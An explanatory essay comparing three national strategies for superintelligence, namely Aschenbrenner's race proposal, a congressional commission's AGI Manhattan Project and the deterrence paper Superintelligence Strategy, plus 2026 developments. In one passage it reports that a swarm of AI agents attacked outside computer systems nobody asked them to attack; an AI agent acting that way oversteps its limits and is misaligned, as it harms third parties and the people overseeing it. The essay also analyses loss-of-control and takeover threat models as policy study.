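# Deterrence or racing to win: how safety-minded authors disagree about national strategy for superintelligence

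## The three proposals and what their authors agree on

Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. Advice to governments on national strategy covers whether to build it, how fast, and what to do if a rival builds it first. Most of this advice concerns the United States and China, whose companies compete near the front of the field. Some authors believe such systems could escape human control, with catastrophic results, yet recommend opposite policies. Three documents published between June 2024 and March 2025 shaped the current debate.

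### Three documents in nine months

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the first proposal, the essay series *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024, when he was in his early twenties. It concludes that the United States must reach superintelligence first. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on its Superalignment team, which studied how to keep AI smarter than people under human control. OpenAI fired him that April. By his own account, related by The New Atlantis in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety research document, and OpenAI treated this as a leak. He launched an investment fund for advanced AI alongside the essays. He wrote them for a general audience, and opened his announcement in an investor's terms: "Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI." Axios (2024),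 in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, put the series at 50,000 words and 165 pages. It found the essays a useful synthesis of what senior people in Silicon Valley were telling one another, but said they relied on "lots of speculation and projection".

The second document is the *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in October 2000 to report each year on how trade and economic ties with China affect American security. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, which they sent to the leaders of both chambers on November 19, 2024. The commissioners ranked ten of its 32 recommendations highest, and the first of these is a crash program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to acquire artificial general intelligence. The other nine cover subjects such as duty-free parcels, product recalls and Chinese batteries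 on the electrical grid.

The commissioners treat AI as one more technology in which China might pull ahead. In the chapter behind the recommendation, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the key findings on AI compare the two countries' chips, cloud computing, models and data. Safety comes up in a passage on whether developers should publish their models, as an argument that advocates of closed models make. In *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024), which presented the report to the public, the commission's chairman listed AI beside semiconductors, quantum technologies and biotechnology and did not mention artificial general intelligence or any danger that people might lose control of it. The commission's proposal matters to the debate because an official body made it. But since its case rests on competition with China, it offers little help in deciding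 how much danger from AI itself a country should accept in order to win.

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) replied with *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper criticizes the commission's project by name and argues that rivals would sabotage any such bid for dominance, so the great powers would do better to deter one another. Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt had been chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI systems. They wrote for policymakers. In *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, which announced the paper, the Center for AI Safety directed policy professionals to a longer "expert version" that also covers terrorism, chip smuggling, military procurement and the law of AI agents.

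### Concepts from AI research

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI about as capable as people across nearly all mental work. Aschenbrenner uses a practical test: whether a system could do the job of a remote worker, including that of an AI researcher. The commissioners set a higher bar, perhaps unintentionally. They define AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and add that these "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first phrase fits the ordinary meaning of AGI, but the second comes close to describing superintelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues read the proposal as a plan "to build superintelligence". Other countries should find the plan more alarming on that reading, because a system that outperforms every living engineer threatens a rival state far more than one that matches a good engineer.

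The term also translates poorly into Chinese. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a working paper for the same commission, repeats the 2024 definition and contrasts it with China's "general AI". Chinese documents use that phrase for broadly capable systems without measuring them against human intelligence, and Chinese policy ties it to aims such as more productive factories. An official Chinese promise of progress in general AI is therefore weak evidence that Beijing has entered a race to AGI as Washington understands it.

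Both texts that take AI's dangers seriously describe AI research as the route from AGI to superintelligence. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that a machine with human abilities would soon surpass people. The mathematician I. J. Good later described how a machine could do this by redesigning itself in a rapid cycle of improvements, which he called an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues instead describe a population of AI systems that design the next generation without human help. They call this process an "intelligence recursion" and reserve "explosion" for one possible result, which occurs only if the cycles are fast and the gains do not soon level off.

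They illustrate it by calculating that 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed would supply the labor of a million researchers. They nevertheless assume only a tenfold speedup in overall progress, which would still pack ten years of AI development into one. Aschenbrenner arrives at roughly the same figure and explains why the speedup should be so much smaller than the increase in labor. Researchers need chips to run their experiments, and adding researchers does not add chips. He also allows that the last tenth of a researcher's job might resist automation and delay progress by a year or two. The tenfold figure is a judgment in both texts, and nobody had measured it when they were written.

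Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop powerful AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how this can happen without a malfunction, as companies and armies hand over one decision after another, each for a sensible reason, until nobody could switch the systems off without wrecking the economy that depends on them. They also consider someone deliberately releasing a capable agent without safeguards. The case most relevant to national strategy is a recursion that moves too fast for people to supervise, because a government might start one in the hope of overtaking a rival.

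### Concepts from the study of war

States have no higher authority that will reliably come to their aid, so each arms to protect itself. Its neighbors cannot be sure the weapons are only for defense, so they arm in turn, and all of them may end up less safe even though none wanted a fight. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. With AI, an American project begun to keep China from dominating the United States would look to Beijing much like an attempt to dominate China.

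Hendrycks and colleagues attribute competition between states more to self-protection than to ambition, and they recall drastic measures that fear of a rising rival has led people to consider. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program.

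Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, is a common explanation of why the nuclear powers have not gone to war with one another. Each side can destroy the other even if the other strikes first, so neither has anything to gain by striking. This requires enough weapons to survive a surprise attack, and then get through the attacker's defenses, to do unbearable damage in a second strike. This is why nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines and mount others on mobile launchers.

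To see how the two conditions work together, suppose a state owns 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95 percent of them. The remaining fifty are enough to ruin the attacker. But if the attacker has a missile shield that stops nine warheads in ten, only five get through, and a reckless government might persuade itself that it could bear five. The shield makes attack more tempting, even though it sounds purely defensive. The United States and the Soviet Union understood this and limited such shields in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

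A decisive advantage is a lead in AI large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, including nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues call this dominance a "strategic monopoly". They distinguish it from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state might, for example, wreck a rival's infrastructure with a sudden cyberattack but would still have to fear the rival's missiles. To gain a monopoly, the state would also have to defeat the second strike. Aschenbrenner and his critics imagine much the same method, in which sensors find submarines and mobile launchers, and missile defenses stop whatever is left. In the example above, AI would push both the 95 percent and the nine in ten toward a hundred percent at the same time.

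### What the two main texts share

Aschenbrenner and the three authors who answered him agree on a good deal, most of which the commission does not share. They agree that superintelligence may come soon. Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", chiefly because he extends past growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and he expects superintelligence about a year after AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues set no date, but they observe that AI researchers now anticipate superintelligence and that large corporations are already funding several projects to build it. A five-year delay would weaken Aschenbrenner's case more than theirs, since much of his urgency depends on his timeline. He gave American laboratories 12 to 24 months to secure their secrets before the important ones leaked to China.

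They also agree that superintelligence could give its owner decisive power. Both texts cite the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, in which a small force with better technology overcame an empire. The comparison illustrates how large a gap they have in mind, but it can't show that AI would open such a gap, or how long a country would need to turn a research lead into deployed weapons. Aschenbrenner is more certain, writing that a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mostly write "may" and "might".

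All four authors call the loss of human control a grave danger. Aschenbrenner regards controlling superhuman systems as an unsolved technical problem that researchers can probably solve, given time, and he thinks a country might have to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure. Hendrycks and colleagues are more pessimistic, and consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people start a recursion at full speed, even with the best existing safeguards. The danger supports a very different policy if a six-month pause might fix it than if loss of control is the expected outcome.

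Neither Aschenbrenner nor his three critics would leave superintelligence to the market. He writes that it "is a matter of national security", and they write that it is "inescapably" one. He expects the US government to take over the development of AGI within a few years, as the stakes become clear and companies' security proves too weak. His critics think that companies cannot keep the state out, and that voluntary pauses by industry will not stop a race that militaries want to win.

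Finally, all four want to keep the most dangerous systems away from terrorists and rogue states. Aschenbrenner worries about theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, because whoever copies them has the system. He asks what North Korea's biological weapons program could do with millions of tireless scientists. Hendrycks and colleagues fear what a group like Aum Shinrikyo could do with guidance from an expert AI. Members of this Japanese cult had limited expertise, but they released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Both texts use the nuclear nonproliferation regime as a model, but Aschenbrenner stresses the American power behind it, while Hendrycks and colleagues stress that rival powers had a common interest in keeping fissile material from terrorists.

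Aschenbrenner concludes from these premises that the United States and its allies should reach superintelligence first, with enough of a lead to slow down for safety and set the terms for everyone else. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that no state should try to get there first, because its rivals would disable the project, and that the great powers should use this threat to restrain one another.

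## The argument that the United States must win

Aschenbrenner makes the case for racing in two chapters of his essay series. "The Free World Must Prevail" explains why the United States has to stay ahead of China, and "The Project" explains why he expects the US government to take charge of the effort. His reasoning has six steps:

1. A country that leads by one to three years in superintelligence could defeat any rival in war, and could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them.
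2. China can close the present gap by building larger datacenters than the United States and stealing American algorithms.
3. A dictator with superintelligence could dominate other countries and rule permanently at home.
4. The democracies, led by the United States, must therefore get there first.
5. They must win by a wide margin, because only a country well ahead can afford to slow down when its AI systems look unsafe.
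6. Once the outcome is clear, the United States can offer China a share of the benefits if it gives up its own bid, and can set safety rules for everyone.

An advocate of American power with no interest in AI safety could accept the first four steps. The claim about slowing down connects the race to the fear of losing control of AI. The congressional commission made a similar recommendation without that claim.

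### The Gulf War comparison

*Situational Awareness* cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that technology can decide a war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. An attacker normally wants three to five times as many troops as a dug-in defender, but the American-led coalition had about the same number of troops as Iraq or fewer. It won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which gave the coalition guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

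Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a few years could matter as much as a lead of decades once did, because he expects superintelligent researchers to pack a century of military progress into less than a decade. A year's lead would then be worth at least ten years of ordinary development, and two or three years would match the gap between the coalition and Iraq in the Gulf War. At the same tenfold pace, a two-month lead would be worth about 20 months of ordinary development, a gap that armies have often coped with. But he also thinks a lead of months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion, because the leader could have systems that shut down a rival's military by hacking while the rival's own systems were still roughly at human level.

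The coalition fought with weapons it had already built in quantity, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner's answer to both differences is that robot factories would turn out millions of interceptors and billions of drones. Drones the size of mice would slip into the rival's territory to find and sabotage its nuclear forces, and thousands of interceptors would meet each missile it launched. He points to Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent. At that rate three missiles would still arrive, which is too many if they carry nuclear warheads. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or what frictions might slow progress. The war against Iraq is good evidence that a gap of 20 to 30 years in fielded weapons can be decisive, but it doesn't show whether AI would produce such a gap, or produce it before a rival reacted.

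### How China could catch up, and why that would matter

In 2024 Aschenbrenner ranked the best Chinese models with those of second-tier American laboratories. He expected this to change once China's leaders became convinced that AGI was near. He pointed to Google, which had looked far behind when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 but was competing seriously a year and a half later.

China would need chips, electricity and algorithms. Its factories could make 7-nanometer chips, about two generations behind the best, and *Situational Awareness* estimates that a Huawei chip of this kind gave a half to a third of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip. Aschenbrenner thinks China could afford the difference. By his figures, making a chip and adding its memory and packaging costs less than 20 percent of what Nvidia charges, and chips make up 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a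 datacenter. Even if manufacturing cost three times as much in China, the datacenter would cost less than 25 percent more. He considers electricity the tighter constraint, because the largest clusters he foresees would draw 100 gigawatts. He thinks China has the advantage there, because in a decade it had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

He estimated that better algorithms account for at least half of AI progress, and he thought the American lead in them might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. He expected China to steal these algorithms unless the laboratories locked down their secrets. Some readers objected that stolen algorithms are useless without know-how that nobody writes down. He answered that Chinese engineers already knew how to run large training jobs, and that someone could explain the rest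 in an hour-long phone call. China might also steal the weights of an AI system able to do AI research, start its own intelligence explosion, and reach superintelligence first by taking fewer precautions.

Aschenbrenner fears a Chinese victory because AI might make a dictatorship permanent. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse orders or join a coup. Robotic forces would obey a single leader, and AI systems could check every citizen for disloyalty. Aschenbrenner doesn't claim to know the right values, but he favors democracies because they can experiment and correct their mistakes, which a permanent regime could not. He says he doesn't know what China's leaders intend, and relies on their record, including the camps in which they held a million Uyghurs.

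The same reasoning applies to an American government with a robotic army. He trusts that courts, Congress and the military's habit of refusing illegal orders would restrain it, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. But robots that always obey would remove the military's check on that government too. An American victory would protect freedom only if somebody had already built a substitute for that check, and he admits that hardly anyone had worked on how the project's checks and balances would operate.

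### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner allows for a six-month pause when AI systems are improving so fast that their developers can't tell whether the newest ones are under control. A country might also move a large share of its chips from making AI more capable to making it safer. Either way, it would, in his phrase, "cash in" part of its lead.

If a country halts for six months while its rival carries on, a two-year lead shrinks to 18 months, but a two-month lead leaves it four months behind. If AI has sped up research tenfold, those four months represent more than three years of ordinary progress. A government that believes a lead of months may decide the world's future won't accept falling behind, so it will press on whatever its engineers advise. With a two-month lead, he writes, "we have no margin at all for safety". Even the winner of such a close race would have come near destruction,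 because both sides would keep introducing weapons that upset deterrence.

He fears losing control of AI, but he recommends that a country hurry while AI is still manageable so that it can go slowly when AI becomes dangerous. The plan depends on his belief that rivals will not slow down together, and he calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". If two countries could agree to stop for the same six months, neither would need a lead in order to pause.

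Competition among American companies can also use up the margin. If several are within weeks of one another, a company that pauses for safety will be overtaken by the others, even if China is two years behind. Aschenbrenner therefore wants one authority to decide whether to pause. He thinks the most likely form of the government project is a joint venture between the laboratories and cloud companies that works for the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He presents this mainly as a prediction, but he also calls it the only sane option.

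He gives an example of the choices its leaders would face. Safety tests on the latest system are ambiguous, and the staff wonder whether to delay the next training run by three months. Then they receive intelligence that China has stolen the model weights and begun its own intelligence explosion. He doesn't say what they should do. In this case they have lost their lead just when they most want to use it to delay the training run.

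### The deal with China, and the danger on the way to it

Aschenbrenner wants two arrangements with other countries. Close allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would help build superintelligence under an agreement like the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear research. A wider group, including non-democracies, would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and receive a promise that the United States would not use it to attack them. In return, these countries would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept limits on technology with military uses.

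China would get this offer "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". It would have no better option by then, and the offer might dissuade it from a last attempt to sabotage the American effort. In the chapter's final footnote, he predicts a "big incentive to try to disable the enemy superintelligence clusters" before the leader gains a physical advantage, such as a perfect missile defense. He also notes that observers expected China to be ready to invade Taiwan, the center of chip production, by 2027, about when he expected AGI. He compares this to most of the world's uranium lying under Berlin in 1960.

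Aschenbrenner thus foresaw the behavior on which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built their strategy nine months later. He treats it as a danger the project must survive by defending its datacenters, whereas they expect it to stop any such project. His deal does not remove the danger, because a rival has most reason to attack while it can still change the result, and the offer comes only after the result is clear. China would also have to rely on a promise of noninterference from a country able to disarm it at will. Allies with a share in the project might make the promise more believable, but he does not explain what would hold the United States to it.

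### Would being first bring decisive power?

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, rejects the idea that AGI automatically brings geopolitical dominance. It describes five mechanisms by which the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops. On this view, a government that reaches AGI first may still fail to turn it into power.

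Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what a country is supposed to lead in. He lists a dozen possibilities, including scientific discovery, cyber defense, robotics, manufacturing and the ability to work AI into institutions, and the same country may not lead in all of them. A lead matters militarily when it lets one side do something the other cannot counter, such as attack the other's weapons networks in a way it can neither detect nor recover from. Drones need minerals, components, factories, trained units and transport, however good their software is. Aschenbrenner would answer that robots will do this work. But existing factories have to build the first robots, and Bauschard suggests that China might have the stronger robotics industry. So for some time after a laboratory produced superintelligence, its government would still depend on ordinary industry, and rival countries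 could still respond.

Other writers doubt that any country will gain a decisive lead. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* treats AI as a technology that improves continuously, with no threshold beyond which one country has won. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that dominance depends on a breakthrough that its owner can keep from others, and reports that even many optimistic researchers had grown skeptical that AI would rapidly improve itself. That skepticism has not held up well. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He described this as happening across the industry, so his account supports Aschenbrenner's claim about speed better than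 the claim that one country will pull away.

Economic growth offers a slower route to dominance. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, from the research nonprofit Forethought, considers what happens if AGI makes growth speed up. If two countries follow the same path a year apart, the leader's economy is about 19 percent larger while both double every four years, twice as large once they double every year, and 16 times as large once they double every three months. The leader pulls further ahead in size without any conquest, even though it stays only one year ahead. The paper deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to prevent this.

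Rivals might also catch up by copying. In 2026 RAND, a policy research institute, introduced the term "decisive economic advantage" to distinguish a lead that reinforces itself from a temporary head start. A companion essay, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, describes how Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home, but it spread anyway. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues in reply that spies and leaks work at human speed. If a country were advancing at a hundred times the normal pace, its rivals would not learn its secrets a hundred times faster. This is a good answer where the secrets are ideas that people must study and apply, but it is weaker against the theft of model weights, which Aschenbrenner feared, because the weights give a rival the finished system.

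The companion essay concludes that if advantage comes mostly from the amount of hardware a country owns, then investment and large-scale use matter more than reaching the frontier first. A government that believed this would worry less about a few months' delay in research and more about its supply of chips and power.

### Would a racing state spend its lead?

According to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), the United States had a research lead of only a few months by late 2026. A six-month delay would use up all or nearly all of it. By the standard of *Situational Awareness*, the country was much closer to the reckless two-month race than to the safe two-year one. Amodei nevertheless proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Bauschard reports that Amodei would let the democracies slow down only by the amount of their lead over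 projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. This is Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to make time for safety, applied when the lead was small.

Parrack argues that the United States could pause and still catch up, because its main advantage is in computing power. He estimates that it has nine times as much as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if both started from equally capable AI, because extra researchers and experiments bring diminishing returns. At that rate, an American laboratory that paused until it was three months behind would need a little over three months at full speed to catch up. The calculation assumes that being behind does not slow the laboratory's own research. During an intelligence explosion it might, because the rival would have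 better AI researchers, even if it had fewer of them.

Parrack also calculates that if China devoted half its computing power to AI research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for other uses. He calls a lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can steal it overnight, and he would use a slower pace to improve security. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* likewise estimates that the safety measures advocates have asked for would set the United States back perhaps 1 or 2 percent in the race, while it has a tenfold advantage in computing power. So as of late 2026, the United States looks able to be cautious without losing the race, as long as its advantage in chips lasts and matters as much as these writers think.

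Politicians may refuse even a manageable delay. In September 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down. Two days later, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He did not want to give up the American lead over China, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) adds that Trump and his allies dismissed the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving, and that a divided Congress was doing little about AI.

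Aschenbrenner could say that governments behave this way when their lead is short, which is why he wanted a long one. The episode doesn't show how a government two years ahead would act. But fear of giving up an edge is a reason to refuse however long the lead is, and a government will rarely know how long it is. It can test a rival's published models but must guess what the rival keeps in its laboratories. Officials who suspect that their two-year lead might really be six months will act on the shorter estimate.

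The events of 2026 also reversed the roles Aschenbrenner had assigned. He expected companies to rush because of commercial pressure, and thought only a government could make the hard decision to wait. Instead, company leaders asked for a coordinated slowdown and the president rejected it. Parrack recounts that by late October OpenAI had lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release. A developer will evidently stop after its own systems misbehave. Aschenbrenner's strategy requires a government to stop because of an ambiguous warning while a feared rival continues, which is harder.

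### Does the argument help to create the race?

Silicon Valley had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence before the idea "hit the mainstream" with Aschenbrenner's manifesto, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to secure such an effort. One objection to the manifesto is that its forecast of a Chinese crash effort could come true partly because people believe it. Suppose American officials read that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all others, and announce that the United States will be that country. Chinese officials, who can read the same essays, would see a rival seeking the power to disarm them and begin the effort Aschenbrenner predicted.

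*Please don't win the AI race* asks American readers to imagine that China's public models are about six months ahead, that nobody knows how far ahead its secret ones are, and that American informants are disappearing from its laboratories. Few Americans would then trust a Chinese promise to behave well after winning. The essay concludes that pushing to win would be a blunder even if American superintelligence were certain to stay under control. Bauschard makes a similar point, citing a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. It says that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. On this reasoning, Chinese leaders would see the wide lead that Aschenbrenner wants for safety as a sign that they were running out of time to act.

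He can reply that the incentives he described exist whatever anyone writes. China's leaders can see models improving, revenues growing and datacenters going up, and he expected these signs to alert them. The belief also predates his essays. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to the Biden administration, which restricted China's access to advanced chips partly out of fear that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

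This reply is a better defense of the forecast than of the advice. Chinese leaders would have noticed powerful AI anyway, but how threatened they feel also depends on what Americans say they will do with it. Aschenbrenner proposes using the lead to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world", which is more alarming than a plan to keep up or defend oneself. He might say that a rival would assume the worst anyway. Hsiao (2026) offers some support for that in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reporting that Chinese state media described even the executives' call to slow down as an American containment strategy.

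*How did Leopold do*, a review of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, found little or no evidence that China has pushed to scale up AI in the way American companies have. This counts against the strongest version of the objection, that his essays set off a race, because there should have been more sign of one after two years. It also counts against his advice that the United States plan for an all-out Chinese effort. American talk of a race may have damaged trust between the two governments more than it increased Chinese investment.

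### His 2024 forecasts in late 2026

Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027, a government project in 2027 or 2028, an intelligence explosion underway by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030. None of these dates had passed by December 2026, but some of the trends behind his predictions were clear.

Aschenbrenner's forecasts about the technology have held up well. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard*, from mid-2026, found that investment had exceeded even his projections. It left open whether AGI would arrive by 2027, because AI had not yet carried out research from start to finish without human help. A few months later, Amodei described AI already speeding up the development of its successors, two years before Aschenbrenner expected an intelligence explosion. That pace fits Aschenbrenner's timetable and may be ahead of it. The objection that his dates are absurd is therefore a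 weaker reason to dismiss his strategy than it seemed in 2024.

He was less accurate about China. He expected algorithms to be the American strength and feared that China would build more computing capacity. By 2026 the Americans had a huge advantage in capacity and only a small one in the quality of their models. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest over $53 billion in three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. That is an average of about nine times Alibaba's yearly spending for each American company. *How did Leopold do* adds that Beijing had discouraged or delayed imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, apparently because it cared more about building up Huawei than about reaching AGI soon.

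Chinese models nevertheless improved. Aschenbrenner had expected future open models, which anyone can download, to lag a couple of years behind the best proprietary ones. The mid-2026 scorecard put two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, three to six months behind, at a fraction of the price, and credited them with real design innovations. It marked his forecast of a lasting American advantage from secret algorithms as wrong. He could fairly answer that he had made this advantage conditional on much better security. But theft alone does not explain models with new ideas, so better security at American laboratories would not by itself have preserved a two-year lead.

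Chinese policy also has other aims. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the different directions Chinese developers have taken to industry shortages and Beijing's priorities. This makes a sprint toward superintelligence look less urgent, though China could change course quickly if its leaders came to share Aschenbrenner's view.

Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* is a later argument for winning that takes these facts into account. The company still says democracies must lead, but it starts from the computing power they already have and describes the task as "largely to avoid squandering our advantage". A country in that position mainly needs to keep its chips from its rivals, and has less need for the wartime mobilization that Aschenbrenner described.

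Aschenbrenner's forecast about government remains his most doubtful. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviewed the evidence up to May 2026 and found that the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the democracies had formed no coalition to build superintelligence. Washington had also loosened the export controls that Aschenbrenner had praised as a "huge deal". He had expected a frightening demonstration of AI to change policy as suddenly as Covid did in March 2020, when the United States ignored the danger until it was obvious and then shut down within weeks. In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident helped persuade Amodei that AI companies had to slow down, but it injured no one and did little economic damage, and the president still preferred minimal regulation.

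A more harmful incident could still bring about the project by the end of 2028. The government would then take over with a lead of months and little time to build the security and chain of command that Aschenbrenner thought would take a couple of years.

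## The call for an AGI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It proposed that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and datacenter companies, and fund them. Congress normally approves funding one year at a time, which makes the government an unreliable customer for a company that must borrow to build a datacenter.

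The secretary of defense would also give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority rating for defense orders. A factory that receives a DX-rated order for transformers or cooling equipment has to fill it before commercial orders and lower-rated military orders.

The recommendation is only a few sentences long and specifies no budget, leader, site or deadline. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the commission stressed partnerships with private companies but gave no specific investment strategies. The proposal has little in common with the wartime Manhattan Project, a government organization run by an army general, because the commission wanted to pay existing companies to develop AGI faster.

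Aschenbrenner wanted a project under a single authority that could guard the model weights and stop work for safety. The commission's recommendation provides for neither. It would give companies public money but leave them as rivals, so development would speed up, as he wanted, with no means of slowing it down.

### The commission's evidence about China

Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the US military. The commission's chapter on emerging technologies supports the weaker claim that China wants to lead in AI generally. In July 2017, two months after a Google program beat China's top Go player, China's cabinet issued a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The commission cites an estimate that state-led investment in Chinese semiconductors had passed $150 billion since 2014.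 Chinese ministries also planned to raise the country's total computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025.

The commissioners describe what China wants AI for, including unmanned weapons, military decision-making and more productive factories. A government could pursue all of these without trying to build AGI. They also say China was behind. Chinese chipmakers trailed by about five years in mass production of the most advanced processors. More than a dozen industry insiders and engineers told the *New York Times* in early 2024 that Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI, and Alibaba's chairman put the gap at two years. By June 2024, some analysts thought two Chinese models had roughly matched GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best.

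Chinese regulators were also burdening their own developers. They required companies to test their models for political safety with 20,000 to 70,000 questions, and to submit thousands more that the models would refuse to answer. One might expect a government in a desperate race to drop such rules, though it might also consider them essential to its survival.

China may have been racing to catch up, but the commissioners cite no Chinese program, budget or order aimed at AGI. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, went through the report on the day of its release and found only a handful of mentions of AGI in 793 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He compared the commission's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviets turned out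 to have four intercontinental missiles, while the Americans had dozens.

Lovely also listed technical mistakes. The commissioners refer to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and call OpenAI a model when it is a company. These mistakes suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the draft, but they are not evidence about China's intentions. The missing evidence is the more serious problem, though the commissioners may have known things they could not print. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission received classified briefings and put some of what it learned into a classified annex. Readers without access to the annex had only Helberg's word for the most important claim behind the proposal.

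### The objection that China would not wait

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued against the proposal in March 2025, but they pictured something closer to the original Manhattan Project than what the commission had described. In their version, the government uses the Defense Production Act, the law behind DX ratings, to send AI chips to a compound in the American desert. Satellites could easily find the compound, and an enemy could attack it before the project finished its work. Many of the best researchers at American laboratories are Chinese nationals or have family in rival countries. The project would be easier to spy on if it hired them, but it would lose much of its talent if it didn't.

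Part of this objection depends on the desert compound. The commission's companies would have built datacenters in many places, which would be harder to disable all at once. But Congress could hardly fund a race to AGI in secret, because Chinese leaders would learn of the goal from the law itself.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would feel threatened whether the project succeeded or failed. Americans could dominate China if they built superintelligence and kept control of it, and if they lost control, it might kill everyone, including people in China. Chinese leaders would therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it was complete. Hendrycks and colleagues think the project's supporters simply assume that China would not interfere.

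The paper lays out the possible outcomes as a tree, which first branches on whether China disables the project. If it does, the two nuclear powers are in an escalating conflict. If it doesn't, one of them pulls ahead, and it may not be the United States.

If China pulls ahead, it may fail to control its intelligence recursion, the process in which AI systems design their successors. That failure would end in "omnicide", the death of everyone. If China keeps control and builds a superweapon, one that can overcome nuclear deterrence, it would crush the United States. If it keeps control but builds no superweapon, the two countries would be left in an escalating conflict.

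The same possibilities follow if the United States pulls ahead. Loss of control again ends in omnicide, and a superweapon lets the United States crush China. The paper gives most attention to the case in which the Americans keep control but get neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. The balance of power has barely shifted, yet Beijing condemns the American bid for dominance as a severe escalation, so the United States has suffered the diplomatic consequences and gained very little.

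*Superintelligence Strategy* describes only one path to American victory, and it has four conditions: China does not sabotage the project, the United States gets ahead, its researchers keep control of the AI, and the AI produces a decisive weapon. If each condition had a 70 percent chance of being met once the earlier ones were, the chance of victory would be about 24 percent. The paper itself gives no probabilities, though it calls extreme escalation the typical result.

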